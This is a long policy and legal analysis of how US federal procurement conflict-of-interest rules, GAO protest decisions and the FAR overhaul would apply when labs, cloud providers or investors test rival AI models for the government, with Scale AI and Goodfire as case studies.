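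Merger law also deals with changes in control, while the affiliate test depends on whether control exists now. If an investor had openly taken control of a lab ten years ago, the CMA would be too late to review the deal, but the two would still be affiliates today. The affiliate test also doesn't require the lab to have sales in any particular country, so the CMA's reason for dropping the Amazon case would be irrelevant to a contracting officer.

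The authorities examined what an investor could make a lab do, not whether the investor would be biased. A conflict of interest can arise from what the investor stands to gain, even if it doesn't control the lab. The CMA concluded that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, but that is little evidence of whether Google's large stake would make it lenient if it tested an Anthropic model for the government.

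An investor's influence matters more when the lab is the tester. If an agency hired OpenAI to test one of Google's models, it would want to know that Microsoft, a Google competitor, had used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own. The CMA was writing about commercial policy, though, and OpenAI told the CMA that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products.

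## Can there be a conflict between firms that are not affiliates?

A contractor can have an organizational conflict of interest without being anyone's affiliate. In the 1995 *Aetna* decision, Lewin-VHI had a conflict only because GAO treated a sister company's interest as Lewin-VHI's own. A cloud provider that owns a tenth of a lab has an interest of its own, because its stake loses value if the lab does badly. A company that competes with the lab or sells it computing also has its own interest.

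Two parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation could apply to a company that tests another firm's model, even if neither firm controls the other. The general definition of an organizational conflict covers any relationship that might bias a contractor's work, and the rule on evaluators covers a contractor that judges a competitor's offer.

Affiliate status matters more when the lab is the tester. If a lab tested a model made by its investor's rival, the lab itself might gain nothing if the model did badly. A critic would have to argue that the lab wanted to please its investor. A similar argument failed in GAO's *Solers Inc., a Peraton Company* (2020).

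### "Other activities or relationships"

The general definition applies when a contractor's "other activities or relationships" make it "unable or potentially unable" to give impartial advice, may impair its objectivity in some other way, or may give it an unfair competitive advantage. GAO went through these three effects in its 2018 *C2C* decision, which appears in Wifcon's *FAR 9.500*, a digest of protest rulings. Because the definition covers potential effects, an agency doesn't have to show that a contractor's judgment has already gone wrong. The definition doesn't list which relationships count or set a minimum amount of money.

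The January 2025 proposal would explicitly mention financial interests. Under the Federal Register text, a firm has impaired objectivity if it or an affiliate has or might have "financial or other interests or an incentive" to give advice that isn't impartial. The wording is awkward, but the more sensible reading is that the interest must give the firm a reason to bias its advice, since nearly every contractor would have a conflict if any financial interest were enough. Shares in the lab being tested would give a firm such a reason.

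The proposal's nine examples of impaired objectivity are mostly about clients, competitors and affiliates. One describes a contractor that supports an agency on an issue while working for others with a competing interest in it. The proposal would also let an officer disqualify a bidder if the work could affect the interests of its "affiliates or clients" and milder measures wouldn't protect the government. A lab that rents computing is a client of the provider, so this language would cover compute contracts more clearly than the current definition does.

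None of the proposal's nine examples describes an ordinary shareholding. The closest is a researcher with "financial or non-financial ties" to a foreign entity that wants an advantage in the field. The proposal says an outsider can exert undue influence through financial support, but it applies this only to foreign entities. An American investor could influence a contractor in the same way.

Disclosure would also become more specific. The contracting officer would have to identify clients and industries that might present a conflict, and bidders would have to report their ties to them. An officer buying model tests could name every frontier lab. After the award, the contractor would have five days to report a new interest, which would help the officer keep track of investments and compute contracts that change every few weeks. But a bidder could withhold information while securities law,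 for example, forbids its release. A provider negotiating a secret investment in a lab might therefore win the testing contract before the officer learned of the deal.

The drafters of the wider overhaul left these changes for later, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Even if the changes took effect, they might do less than the wording suggests. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* says many of the provisions codify earlier decisions. If the language on financial interests does only that, the limits in those decisions would still apply.

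### Subcontracts and business partnerships

GAO's *L-3 Services, Inc* (2009) shows how remote a financial tie can be before it no longer creates a conflict of interest. In 2005, Femme Comp, Inc. (FCI) began helping the Air Force plan a contract to combine communications work at seven bases. SI International was its subcontractor. General Dynamics Information Technology later bid for the contract with SI on its team, and FCI's employees advised the officials who scored the bids. General Dynamics won at $271 million. L-3, which had bid $244 million, argued that FCI and SI were too close for FCI to advise on a bid that included SI.

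GAO rejected this argument. FCI and SI had no corporate relationship, so FCI was not judging itself, an affiliate or a competitor's products. GAO gave no weight, at least in these circumstances, to the two companies' hopes of doing more planning work together, because these were only plans. GAO looks for "a direct financial benefit" to the firm with the alleged conflict, and it called the idea that FCI would profit from a good score for General Dynamics "too remote". L-3 won its protest on other grounds, because SI had helped to plan the contract it was now going to work on and had seen nonpublic information.

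In *Solers*, the government's adviser and the winning bidder were still working together. The Defense Information Systems Agency wanted a contractor to maintain DIBNet, a website for exchanging cyber threat information with defence companies. It told bidders that VISTA Technology Services, a small business, would supply advisers who could see every part of their bids. Booz Allen Hamilton won with a bid of $36.7 million, while Solers bid $33.0 million. VISTA's website listed Booz Allen as a business partner.

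The contracting officer sent questions to VISTA's two advisers and to executives at both companies. VISTA was Booz Allen's subcontractor on two contracts, one with five active orders, and Booz Allen was VISTA's on a third. VISTA also disclosed an agreement to pursue two more contracts with Booz Allen, which Booz Allen had not listed. Booz Allen said it had left VISTA out of its original disclosure because none of their shared work was for this agency. The officer found no conflict.

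GAO thought that finding reasonable. VISTA's staff had reviewed documents and done administrative work but had not scored bids or recommended a winner, and VISTA's chief executive had stated that the company would gain nothing from Booz Allen's win. Solers replied that a small company that relied on Booz Allen for business clearly had an interest in its success, and that the officer should have looked into how dependent VISTA was. GAO treated this as mere disagreement with the officer's conclusions.

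GAO did not rule out that financial dependence can create a conflict. VISTA's statement dealt with the DIBNet contract, while the argument from dependence was about VISTA's wider business with Booz Allen, and GAO did not explain why the statement was an answer to that argument. A company that scored AI models would be doing the work that VISTA's staff had not done, so it could rely only on the other of GAO's two reasons, and only if it had nothing to gain from the result.

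### Merger talks in Turner Construction

An investor may plan to buy a firm, or a larger share of one it already partly owns. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered a planned purchase in *Turner Construction Co. v. United States* (2011). A subsidiary of the engineering company AECOM had helped the Army plan a new hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. Turner won the contract to build it, with the architecture firm Ellerbe Becket on its team. AECOM and Ellerbe Becket discussed a merger during the competition, and AECOM bought the firm soon after the award.

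Losing bidders protested, and GAO sustained their protests in 2010 because it thought the merger talks had aligned the interests of a firm that had advised the Army with those of a firm on the winning team. The Army followed GAO's recommendation and dropped Turner, which sued. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Turner, and the appeals court agreed. The contracting officer had investigated and found no significant conflict, and in the court's view GAO had overridden those findings without hard facts.

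Merger talks can still matter after *Turner*. A protester with evidence that the planners knew of the talks and favoured the other firm, or passed it information, would have a much better case. But a general expectation that one firm will buy another is unlikely to be enough. The same reasoning would probably apply to a cloud provider that has only discussed investing in a lab.

A convertible note, or an option to buy shares at a fixed price, already rises in value with the lab's share price. An officer could therefore treat either one as a present interest, without having to predict whether the investor will ever own the shares.

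### When the tester is a competitor

Read literally, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's rule on evaluators (*9.505-3 Providing evaluation services*) covers a competitor's products only if the competitor has made a bid, and a lab that provides a model for a safety test usually has not made one.

GAO has also found impaired objectivity in work other than evaluating bids, and it listed some of these cases in *L-3 Services*. In *Alion* (2006), the winning contractor would have analysed and made recommendations about products that it or its competitors might make. In *Ktech* (2000), a firm helped to decide how strict a set of tests should be and monitored them, while also conducting them as a subcontractor. Both cases are closer to model testing than the text of the rule is. A frontier lab that tested a rival's model and advised on its release would be in much the same position as the contractor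 in *Alion*.

The *C2C* decision describes how such a bias might work. Maximus decided Medicare appeals, and its subsidiary had a contract to refer some later rulings for further review. C2C, a competitor, complained that the group had a reason to hide problems with its own decisions and emphasise discrepancies in its rivals' work. GAO sustained the protest, repeating that a contractor's objectivity can be impaired when its work could affect "its own interests or the interests of its competitors", according to Wifcon.

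GAO also treated rivalry as a possible source of conflict in *Celadon Laboratories* (2006). The people who reviewed the proposals worked for companies that promoted a technology in competition with the protester's. GAO sustained the protest because the agency had not properly considered whether those jobs gave them a conflict. The decision concerned individual reviewers, so it applies only by analogy to a company hired to test models. But it supports the view that a reviewer can have a conflict simply because their employer sells a competing product, even if they have no relationship with the company under review and no stake in it.

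The rule on evaluators doesn't define "competitor". Two companies that sell general-purpose AI models to the same customers clearly compete. A chip maker with no model of its own competes with other chip makers, so the rule wouldn't cover its test of a lab that buys its chips. It wouldn't cover an investor with no rival product either. An agency would need to use the general definition in both cases.

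Many cloud providers sell models that compete with those of a lab they partly own. The rule would cover such a provider's test of that lab's model because the two firms compete. An officer who considered just the competition might guard only against unfair harshness, for example by letting the lab respond to a draft report. But the lab would be unlikely to complain if the provider had been too lenient in order to protect the value of its shares.

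The rule allows a competitor to evaluate with proper safeguards, so much depends on which safeguards the agency accepts. In GAO's *A Square Group, LLC* (2024), the federal agency that runs Medicare had chosen the company Cogent People to check data for its health insurance marketplace. One of Cogent's subcontractors produced some of that data under another contract. Nobody disputed that this was a conflict, and nobody had to show that the subcontractor was Cogent's affiliate. Similarly, an independent testing company could create a conflict in its own contract by hiring the cloud provider of the lab whose model it is testing.

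Cogent promised to keep the subcontractor's staff away from checking payment data. But the contract also covered enrolment data, and one of the subcontractor's employees was in charge of checking it. The agency claimed the two terms were interchangeable, but GAO disagreed. Cogent's staffing plan also assigned several of the subcontractor's employees to the payment work they were supposed to avoid, and the agency had not considered how the promised barrier would affect the work. GAO sustained the protest on both points. An agency that accepted a similar promise from a lab's competitor would have to check who would write the prompts, run the tests and grade the answers.

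### Hard facts and deference

GAO requires a protester to present "hard facts" that show the contractor's competing interest and how its work could affect that interest. The protester doesn't need to prove bias, because GAO presumes harm once it finds a conflict. In *C2C*, the hard facts were the structure of the two contracts, which put one company in a position to review rulings on its parent's decisions.

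A securities filing can establish the size of a stake in an AI company. An outsider would have more trouble showing how a test would affect the investor, especially if the terms of a licence or revenue share are secret. Without those terms, a protester might have a strong suspicion but little that GAO would count as fact.

The 2025 proposal similarly says that contracting officers should not disqualify a contractor on "mere innuendo and supposition", or because it "could theoretically act in bad faith". This warning ought not to protect a cloud provider that argues its stake proves only that it could be biased, because the proposed definition covers a firm that "may have" an interest in giving slanted advice, and the stake itself is not a supposition. But the warning could still discourage a cautious officer from excluding a firm over a tie that falls short of control.

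GAO also defers to a contracting officer who has investigated, unless there is clear evidence that the officer's conclusion was unreasonable. The regulation calls for "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion" in deciding whether there is a significant conflict and how to address it. Protesters who lose before GAO have often shown only that another officer might have decided differently.

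GAO does not always defer to a contracting officer's findings, as its decision in *DirectViz Solutions, LLC* (2025) shows. The Army had chosen Peraton for an order worth about $225 million to support its Global Cyber Center. Peraton already had a contract to support the Army Cyber Command, which sits above the centre. The contracting officer investigated twice and found no conflict either time. The officer relied on statements from two officials, Peraton's answers to a questionnaire, and the fact that government staff approved the contractor's work.

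GAO compared the answers with the contracts. Peraton had said that intelligence support for the cyber centres was a job for government staff, but its contract assigned it to the contractor. The officer had not analysed any of the contract sections that the protester cited. GAO concluded that Peraton could be advising the command on work it was doing itself, and sustained the protest. As in *Solutions71* later that year, approval by officials did not resolve the risk of biased advice.

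The officer in *Solers* had also relied heavily on the companies' answers. GAO accepted those answers, although they described a smaller role for VISTA's staff than the agency had announced to bidders. It probably did so because VISTA's work was already finished and the people who did it could describe it. In *DirectViz* most of the work lay ahead, and the contract was the best evidence of what it would involve. A model-testing contract would normally require the contractor to score the model, so a tester couldn't easily claim that its role was only administrative.

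In *L-3 Services*, an officer wrote in April 2005 that SI's conflict could not be mitigated and that the government would probably have to refuse any proposal from it. In June 2006 the same officer found no definite conflict and accepted SI's plan to manage the risk. This second decision depended on a "clean break" between two phases of planning. GAO overturned it because the monthly reports, which he had not considered, showed no such break. If the reports had been less clear, the decision might well have stood.

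If an agency waives a conflict, GAO checks only that the waiver is in writing, describes the extent of the conflict and has the right official's approval. In a 2018 case in the Wifcon digest, the Department of Education waived a possible conflict for SRA. A man who had spent five years checking Dell's work for the department had later helped SRA prepare its bid for related work. GAO upheld the waiver, although it had earlier sustained Dell's protest over the department's investigation.

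The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a contracting officer to give a contractor reasons and a reasonable chance to respond before refusing it an award because of a conflict. A cloud provider about to lose a testing contract over its stake in a lab could therefore argue its case. The regulation doesn't give the same chance to the lab whose model the provider would test.

### How far a stake or a compute contract would count

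None of these decisions depended on a minority shareholding, a loan or a continuing share of revenue, so an officer would have to rely on the definition and on the "direct financial benefit" that GAO looked for in *L-3 Services*. The table applies that test to the main kinds of tie.

| Tester's tie to the lab | Would a test result affect the tester directly? | Nearest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a competing model | Yes, if customers switch | *Alion*: conflict |
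| Owns shares or convertible notes | Yes, in proportion to the holding | None of those above |
| Receives a share of the lab's revenue | Yes, if the result delays or reduces sales, unless a cap on payments makes up the loss later | None of those above |
| Sells computing under a fixed minimum | Usually not, unless the lab might stop paying | *L-3 Services*: too remote |
| Sells computing that the lab can cancel or expand | Possibly, through later orders | *Solers*: finding of no conflict upheld |
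| Has lent the lab money | Only if the result threatens repayment | None of those above |
| Is discussing an investment | Not yet | *Turner*: no hard facts |

In an example with invented numbers, a provider owns a tenth of a lab and has a contract to sell it $20 billion of computing over five years, with a fixed minimum payment. A bad test result delays the lab's next model by three months and cuts the lab's value by $5 billion. The provider loses $500 million on its shares, but the lab's payments under the contract stay the same. The officer would have good reason to count the shares and might reasonably disregard the contract. If the lab were short of cash, the contract could matter more, since a few missed payments would cost the provider more than the fall in its shares.

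The officer would also have to decide whether a loss of $500 million is significant. That is a hundred times a $5 million testing fee, but less than 0.02% of the value of a provider worth $3 trillion. The regulation doesn't specify which comparison to use. In *Aetna*, GAO considered a software deal worth 0.06% of a bidder's price negligible, and Value Health's lawyer had made a large subcontract look smaller by changing the unit of measurement. Comparing the loss with the testing fee is probably better, because it shows how much more the provider has at stake in the result than in doing the test well. But a big company could plausibly reply that its managers wouldn't risk its reputation over 0.02% of its value.

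A conflict is harder to establish when two firms share an investor that controls neither. If a private equity fund controls both a testing company and a lab, the two are affiliates. But if the fund owns 30% of each and controls neither, the testing company itself gains nothing when the lab does well. The fund gains, but without affiliation its interest is not automatically attributed to the tester. A protester could argue that the tester's managers want to please a major shareholder, but would need evidence that the fund had some influence over the work. The result in *Solers* suggests that this would be difficult.

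A tester that competes with the lab is the most likely of these to have a conflict that GAO would recognise, and a large stake in the lab should count as well. A compute contract alone is a weaker case, unless its value depends closely on the model being tested. If an officer examined a large stake and excluded the investor, GAO would very likely uphold the decision. It would probably also uphold a decision to hire the investor if the officer had examined the same stake and put sensible safeguards in place. Two agencies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same company and lab.

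## Do the conflict rules reach the agreements under which models are tested today?

The procurement conflict rules apply when an agency pays a company to test a model. But in much of the government's testing, labs voluntarily let officials examine their models, and as far as is publicly known, federal employees and national laboratories do most of the work. If one lab tested another's model under a research agreement or without payment, the rules might not apply.

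### Who tests models for the government

The main civilian tester is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A year later, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the centre has only the powers the Commerce Department can give it.

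In 2025 the Commerce Department described the centre's job as making voluntary agreements with AI companies and leading unclassified tests of dangerous abilities. A lab can refuse to take part, but refusing carries some risk because the department also administers export controls, which it used in June 2026 to bar Anthropic from supplying two models to foreigners.

The White House has been taking a larger role in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff were already reporting informally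 to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The procurement conflict rules don't cover this kind of pressure because they apply to contractors, not to an agency's political superiors.

Security agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories also test models. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force on national-security testing with ten of those laboratories, the National Security Agency and several other agencies. AI labs also pay private evaluators, but in those cases the government is not buying anything.

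### What the voluntary framework leaves secret

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Conner, the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers were criticising an "ad-hoc" strategy, and technology companies were offering ideas meant to keep them receiving federal contracts.

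*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a September lawsuit over the framework and the lack of detail about how agencies test models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information.

An outsider therefore can't check several points that matter for conflicts of interest:

- whether the framework allows one company to test another's model
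- whether the government pays any company for testing
- whether a company that helps with a test must disclose its stakes in labs and its contracts with them
- whether a lab can see the method and answer a bad result before officials act on it

The secret text might contain good conflict rules, but a lab outside the framework can't know what they are, and neither can an investor or a member of Congress who hasn't seen the text.

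### How the legal form decides which rules apply

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs purchases. It defines a contract as a binding relationship in which a seller must supply goods or services and a buyer must pay for them. A separate statute requires agencies to use a procurement contract when their main purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit. An agency that pays a company to test a model and report the results would therefore normally need a procurement contract, and the conflict rules would apply.

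| Legal form | Example | Do the procurement conflict rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | An agency hires a company to test a lab's model | Yes |
| Order under an existing contract | An agency asks a cloud provider that already works for it to run a test | Yes |
| Contract to run a national laboratory | The laboratory's staff test a model | Yes, with a stricter duty of independence |
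| Research agreement | A lab and a federal laboratory develop a test together | No |
| Other transaction | The Defense Department pays a company for a prototype testing system | No, unless the agreement includes similar terms |
| Unpaid voluntary access | A lab lets government staff test its model | No |

Orders under existing contracts matter because some of the most likely testers already have government contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have held Defense Department cloud contracts since 2022, so an agency might be able to buy a test from one of them without a new open competition. The January 2025 proposal, published in the Federal Register, would require officers to consider conflicts when they award a contract and again when they issue each order. If one agency ordered directly from another's contract, the ordering agency would be responsible for handling any conflict.

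The government may also rent a cloud provider's computers and have its own staff run the tests. The rules would cover that contract too, but impaired objectivity would rarely be the problem because the provider would not be judging the model. The greater danger is that a provider with a competing model might learn something about its rival from the tests run on its machines.

National laboratories come under the procurement rules because contractors run nearly all of them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's long-standing text requires federally funded research centres, which include most of these laboratories, to be free from organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency. This is stricter than subpart 9.5, which lets a contracting officer mitigate a conflict. The Energy Department also has its own disclosure clause for contractors. If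 the government wanted to hire outside testers, conflicts would be better policed at a national laboratory than at a cloud provider.

#### Research agreements

A federal laboratory can work with a company through a cooperative research and development agreement. The government contributes staff, services or equipment, but it can't give the company money. The statute that authorizes these agreements expressly distinguishes them from procurement contracts. It requires agencies to review the conflict-of-interest standards for their own employees, but has no equivalent of subpart 9.5 for the company.

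Agreements with labs can be looser still. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on testing. A memorandum is not a procurement contract if nobody pays for a service under it.

A lab with such an agreement might help develop a test that officials later use on a rival's model. It could suggest tasks on which its own model does well, or argue for a scoring method that makes the rival's model look dangerous. In a procurement, this could amount to biased ground rules. Under a testing agreement, there might be no contract for the lab to win, and it would be up to the officials in charge to notice the problem, though they would not be required to look for it.

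#### Other transactions

An "other transaction" is an agreement that certain agencies can make outside most procurement law, usually for research or prototypes. Congress created the option partly to attract companies that find ordinary government contracting too burdensome. In June 2025 the Defense Department used one to give OpenAI a prototype agreement for AI tools worth up to $200 million. The agreement wasn't for testing other companies' models, but it shows that the department is willing to use other transactions with a frontier lab.

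The department could similarly pay a lab to build a prototype system for finding dangerous abilities in AI models, then try it on a competitor's model. The January 2025 proposal would cover contracts, subcontracts, several kinds of orders and agreements under them, and modifications for new work, but its list doesn't include research agreements or other transactions. GAO generally won't hear a protest over the award of an other transaction unless the protester argues that the agency should have used a procurement contract.

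Agencies can write a duty to disclose conflicts into any agreement, and some do. But the protection then depends on how well the agency negotiates, and a losing competitor usually can't get GAO to review the result.

#### Unpaid testing

When government staff test a model that a lab has provided, there is no outside tester whose interests could bias the result. A criminal statute bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, so an official who owned a large amount of Anthropic stock would ordinarily have to stay out of decisions about Claude.

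The conflict rules would probably not apply to a company that tests a rival's model and gives the government its findings for free, because the government isn't buying anything. An agency can accept free work if the company agrees in writing beforehand not to ask for payment. This matters because the companies with the most to gain from a damaging report on a rival are also the most likely to produce one for free. According to Anthropic, research on a possible jailbreak prompted the order that took two of its models offline in June, so officials do act on such findings.

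The government shouldn't refuse test results because the company that supplied them has a conflict of interest, just as it wouldn't ignore a warning about a faulty aircraft part because a competitor sent it. It can repeat the test and ask the company what it stood to gain, but the conflict rules don't require either step when the government isn't buying anything.

A lab harmed by a free test might argue that the test was a procurement. GAO has treated some contracts that cost the government nothing as procurements when the contractor received some other benefit. The argument would be strongest if the tester received something valuable in return, such as early access to its rival's model.

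### Would model testing fall within the exemptions?

The present subpart 9.5 has no exemption for commercial work. It covers nonprofit contractors as well as companies, and it lists technical evaluations among the kinds of work most likely to involve a conflict. It clearly applies to paid model tests, except for purchases that come under an agency's own conflict-of-interest statute.

The January 2025 proposal would add three exemptions that might matter for model testing.

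The proposed rules would not apply to contracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold, which is $350,000 for most purchases. A short test of a single model might well cost less, even if the tester had billions of dollars at stake in the result. The drafters asked for comments on covering small contracts that lead to larger ones, but covering those would do little for safety tests, which may not lead to any further purchase.

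An agency might buy a ready-made program that automatically attacks a model and scores the results. If a frontier lab made the program, its choice of attacks and its scoring could favour the lab's own model, even if government staff ran every test. The proposal would exempt this purchase from the conflict rules if the program counted as a commercial product. An online subscription to the same program might instead count as a service, which the rules would cover, so whether they apply could depend on how the seller delivers the software.

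**Subcontracts for commercial products or services.** A commercial service is, roughly, one that companies sell competitively in substantial quantities on the open market, at established prices and on standard terms. Testing whether a chatbot gives harmful answers probably qualifies, since businesses already buy such tests. A classified test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no obvious commercial market.

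The proposal would keep main contracts for commercial services within the rules, so a company that an agency hired directly to test models would be covered whether or not the testing counted as a commercial service. The drafters had good reason to include these contracts, since many conflicts arise when the government buys services and the 2022 statute behind the proposal specifically mentions consulting. They also reported that 61% of the above-threshold contracts that agencies awarded through commercial procedures in fiscal year 2023 were for services.

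Subcontracts are a bigger problem. Suppose an agency pays a consulting firm $4 million to assess several models, and the firm pays a cloud provider $1.5 million to run the hacking tests. The provider owns a tenth of one lab and competes with another. If the tests counted as a commercial service, the proposed subpart would not apply to the subcontract, and the subpart's standard disclosure clause would not pass down to the provider.

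The drafters thought that protections in the main contract made it unnecessary to cover these subcontracts. That reasoning works if the consulting firm makes the important judgments. It is much weaker when the provider chooses the attacks, runs them and grades the results, because only the consulting firm has to make disclosures, and it has no stake in any lab. An officer could still treat the firm's reliance on the provider as a conflict in the main contract, since the proposed definition covers relationships with other entities. GAO did something similar under the present rules in *A Square Group*, where a subcontractor's interest created the problem. But the exemption would give the firm an argument against such a finding that it doesn't have under the present rules.

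The proposal also recommends mitigating conflicts by subcontracting the affected work to a firm that has no conflict, as long as the contractor has no influence over how that firm does it. If a lab won a testing contract and subcontracted the testing of its rivals' models to a specialist, the officer would need to know who owned the specialist and which labs it worked for. The commercial exemption would remove the standard clause through which the officer might have learned this, but the officer could ask for the same information before approving the mitigation plan.

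### Which text binds a contracting officer now

In December 2026, an officer who hired a company to test a model would normally follow the agency's interim version of part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which includes the conflict rules. The January 2025 proposal doesn't bind the officer, and the 2022 statute doesn't supply rules the officer could apply directly.

The interim versions come from an overhaul that President Trump ordered in April 2025. The council that writes the regulation published replacement text for each part. Agencies had 30 days to adopt it through a class deviation, an agency-wide permission to depart from the official text, according to National Law Review. Virtually all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). If an agency has not adopted the replacement for part 9, its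 officers still follow the older official text.

Which version applies makes little difference for conflicts of interest, because the overhaul barely changed the rule on evaluators. The definitions in part 2 are also fairly stable. Another Wiley guide, *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, quotes the council's statement that it will not replace all of part 2 before formal rulemaking. An officer buying tests for CAISSI could also use the Commerce Department's own conflict clause, which requires broader disclosure than the general regulation.

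Attempts to rewrite the conflict rules have been slow. The council published a proposal in 2011 and withdrew it in 2021. At the end of 2022, Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) explains that the act directed the council to write new standards but set none itself. Agencies must update their own procedures to match.

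The council published its proposal on January 15, 2025. Five days later, the new administration froze pending regulations for review, which could have led to changes or a longer comment period, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Proposes Substantial Changes to OCI Regulations* (2025). The proposal had not been withdrawn by September 2025, when a regulatory agenda from DOD, GSA and NASA, the three agencies that issue the regulation, still listed it as unfinished.

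The formal rules for the overhaul are being issued in three packages. OMB, the White House budget office, announced the first in June 2026. It included part 3, where the 2025 proposal would have put the conflict rules for organizations. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) lists the rules on personal conflicts among those that part 3 would keep, and mentions no new subpart on organizational conflicts. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* says the most substantive change is a procedure for challenging confidentiality markings on bids. The council seems to have dropped, or at least postponed, moving the organizational rules to part 3.

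The second package, on September 18, covered part 9, which now contains the conflict rules. The public had until October 19 to comment, and the council gave no date for final rules. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* notes that some of the overhaul proposals have absorbed other unfinished rules and gone beyond the interim texts. The council might therefore include the 2025 language on financial interests in a larger rewrite, finish it separately or abandon it. Until a final rule takes effect, the officer has to use the interim text.

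When a conflict seems likely, the regulation requires a notice about it in the solicitation, but it supplies no standard wording, so contracting officers write their own. An officer who wanted to know about minority stakes, convertible notes and compute contracts could already copy the disclosure terms from the 2025 proposal. Agencies could also negotiate the same terms into research agreements and other transactions, and ask for them before accepting a free test, though no general procurement rule requires this.

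## Has a firm partly owned by one lab been hired to test another?

At least one such firm has been hired, though by the lab being tested rather than by a government agency. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a startup in which Anthropic had invested, as one of four outside assessors of its models. Scale AI had an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate models when Meta, which trains its own general AI models, bought about 49% of it in June 2025. It is unclear whether Scale tested a model from one of Meta's rivals under that agreement after the sale.

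In both cases a lab owned part of the tester, so the worry is more about the tester's managers wanting to please a shareholder than about the tester's own finances.

### Scale AI before and after Meta's purchase

Scale's main business has been supplying the labelled examples and human ratings that labs use to train models, but it also tests models. In February 2024 it announced that the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had chosen it to develop ways of testing large language models, the kind behind chatbots, for military use. A year later it announced the agreement with the AI Safety Institute, which made it the first outside company the institute had authorized to evaluate models. Scale and the institute planned to develop the tests together, in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A lab could choose to have Scale test its model and then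 decide whether to share the results with the government.

These terms protected labs better than they protected the government. A lab that distrusted Scale could decline its testing or keep an unfair result private. Officials would have seen only the results that labs chose to share, so they would have had trouble noticing if Scale was lenient.

Meta paid about $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale, which valued the company at about $29 billion. According to press reports, the shares carried no voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI but kept his seat on Scale's board.

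Within days of the sale, Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, made plans to move work for which it had expected to pay about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it said it had begun winding this down before the sale. The labs were mainly concerned about confidentiality, since the data a lab orders can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model. In procurement terms, they feared unequal access to information more than impaired objectivity.

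Their departure may also have increased the risk of bias. Unless Scale replaced the lost business, it would have depended more on sales to Meta, its biggest shareholder.

The Defense Department kept buying from Scale. In August 2025 the Army gave it a research contract worth about $99 million, and in September the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement for up to $100 million of its AI tools. As announced, neither deal was for judging other companies' models, so they don't show that the testing work continued. The fate of Scale's agreement with the AI Safety Institute is less clear. The Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its priorities in the same month as Meta's purchase.

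If an agency had hired Scale to test a Google model that autumn, a contracting officer would probably not have treated Scale as Meta's affiliate, because Meta's nonvoting shares gave it little power to direct the company. Wang's position would have deserved more attention because he was running Meta's AI work while sitting on the board of the company that would have been testing a competitor's model, though one director can't usually decide what a board does. The officer could have required him to stay out of the test, but Scale's managers would still have had a reason to please Meta, which owned 49% of the company.

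### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, a field called interpretability. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, lists Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as organizations that will evaluate how well OpenAI's models follow their intended goals and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The assessments are "embedded" because the organizations' staff work inside OpenAI, with access that outsiders don't normally get.

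Anthropic took part in Goodfire's first large funding round, which raised $50 million in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out the overlap in December. He noted that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement but don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. The stake's current size is also unknown, as are any voting or information rights that came with it.

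Anthropic invested less than the $50 million that Goodfire's funding round raised from all investors. Even the full $50 million would be about 0.003% of the roughly $1.5 trillion at which Fortune valued Anthropic when it listed, so Anthropic has little to gain from a rise in Goodfire's shares. It has far more to gain if OpenAI's models do badly, but as a competitor it would have that interest even without a stake in Goodfire. The stake matters because it could be a channel between Anthropic and the people running the tests.

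OpenAI had the most to fear from that channel, yet it chose Goodfire more than a year after Goodfire announced Anthropic's investment. A lab would not have that choice if the government sent its model to a contractor. OpenAI's consent is some evidence that it didn't expect unfair treatment, but it doesn't prevent leniency. An assessor that wants OpenAI to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, and in Goodfire's case that could easily outweigh any wish to please Anthropic, a small shareholder.

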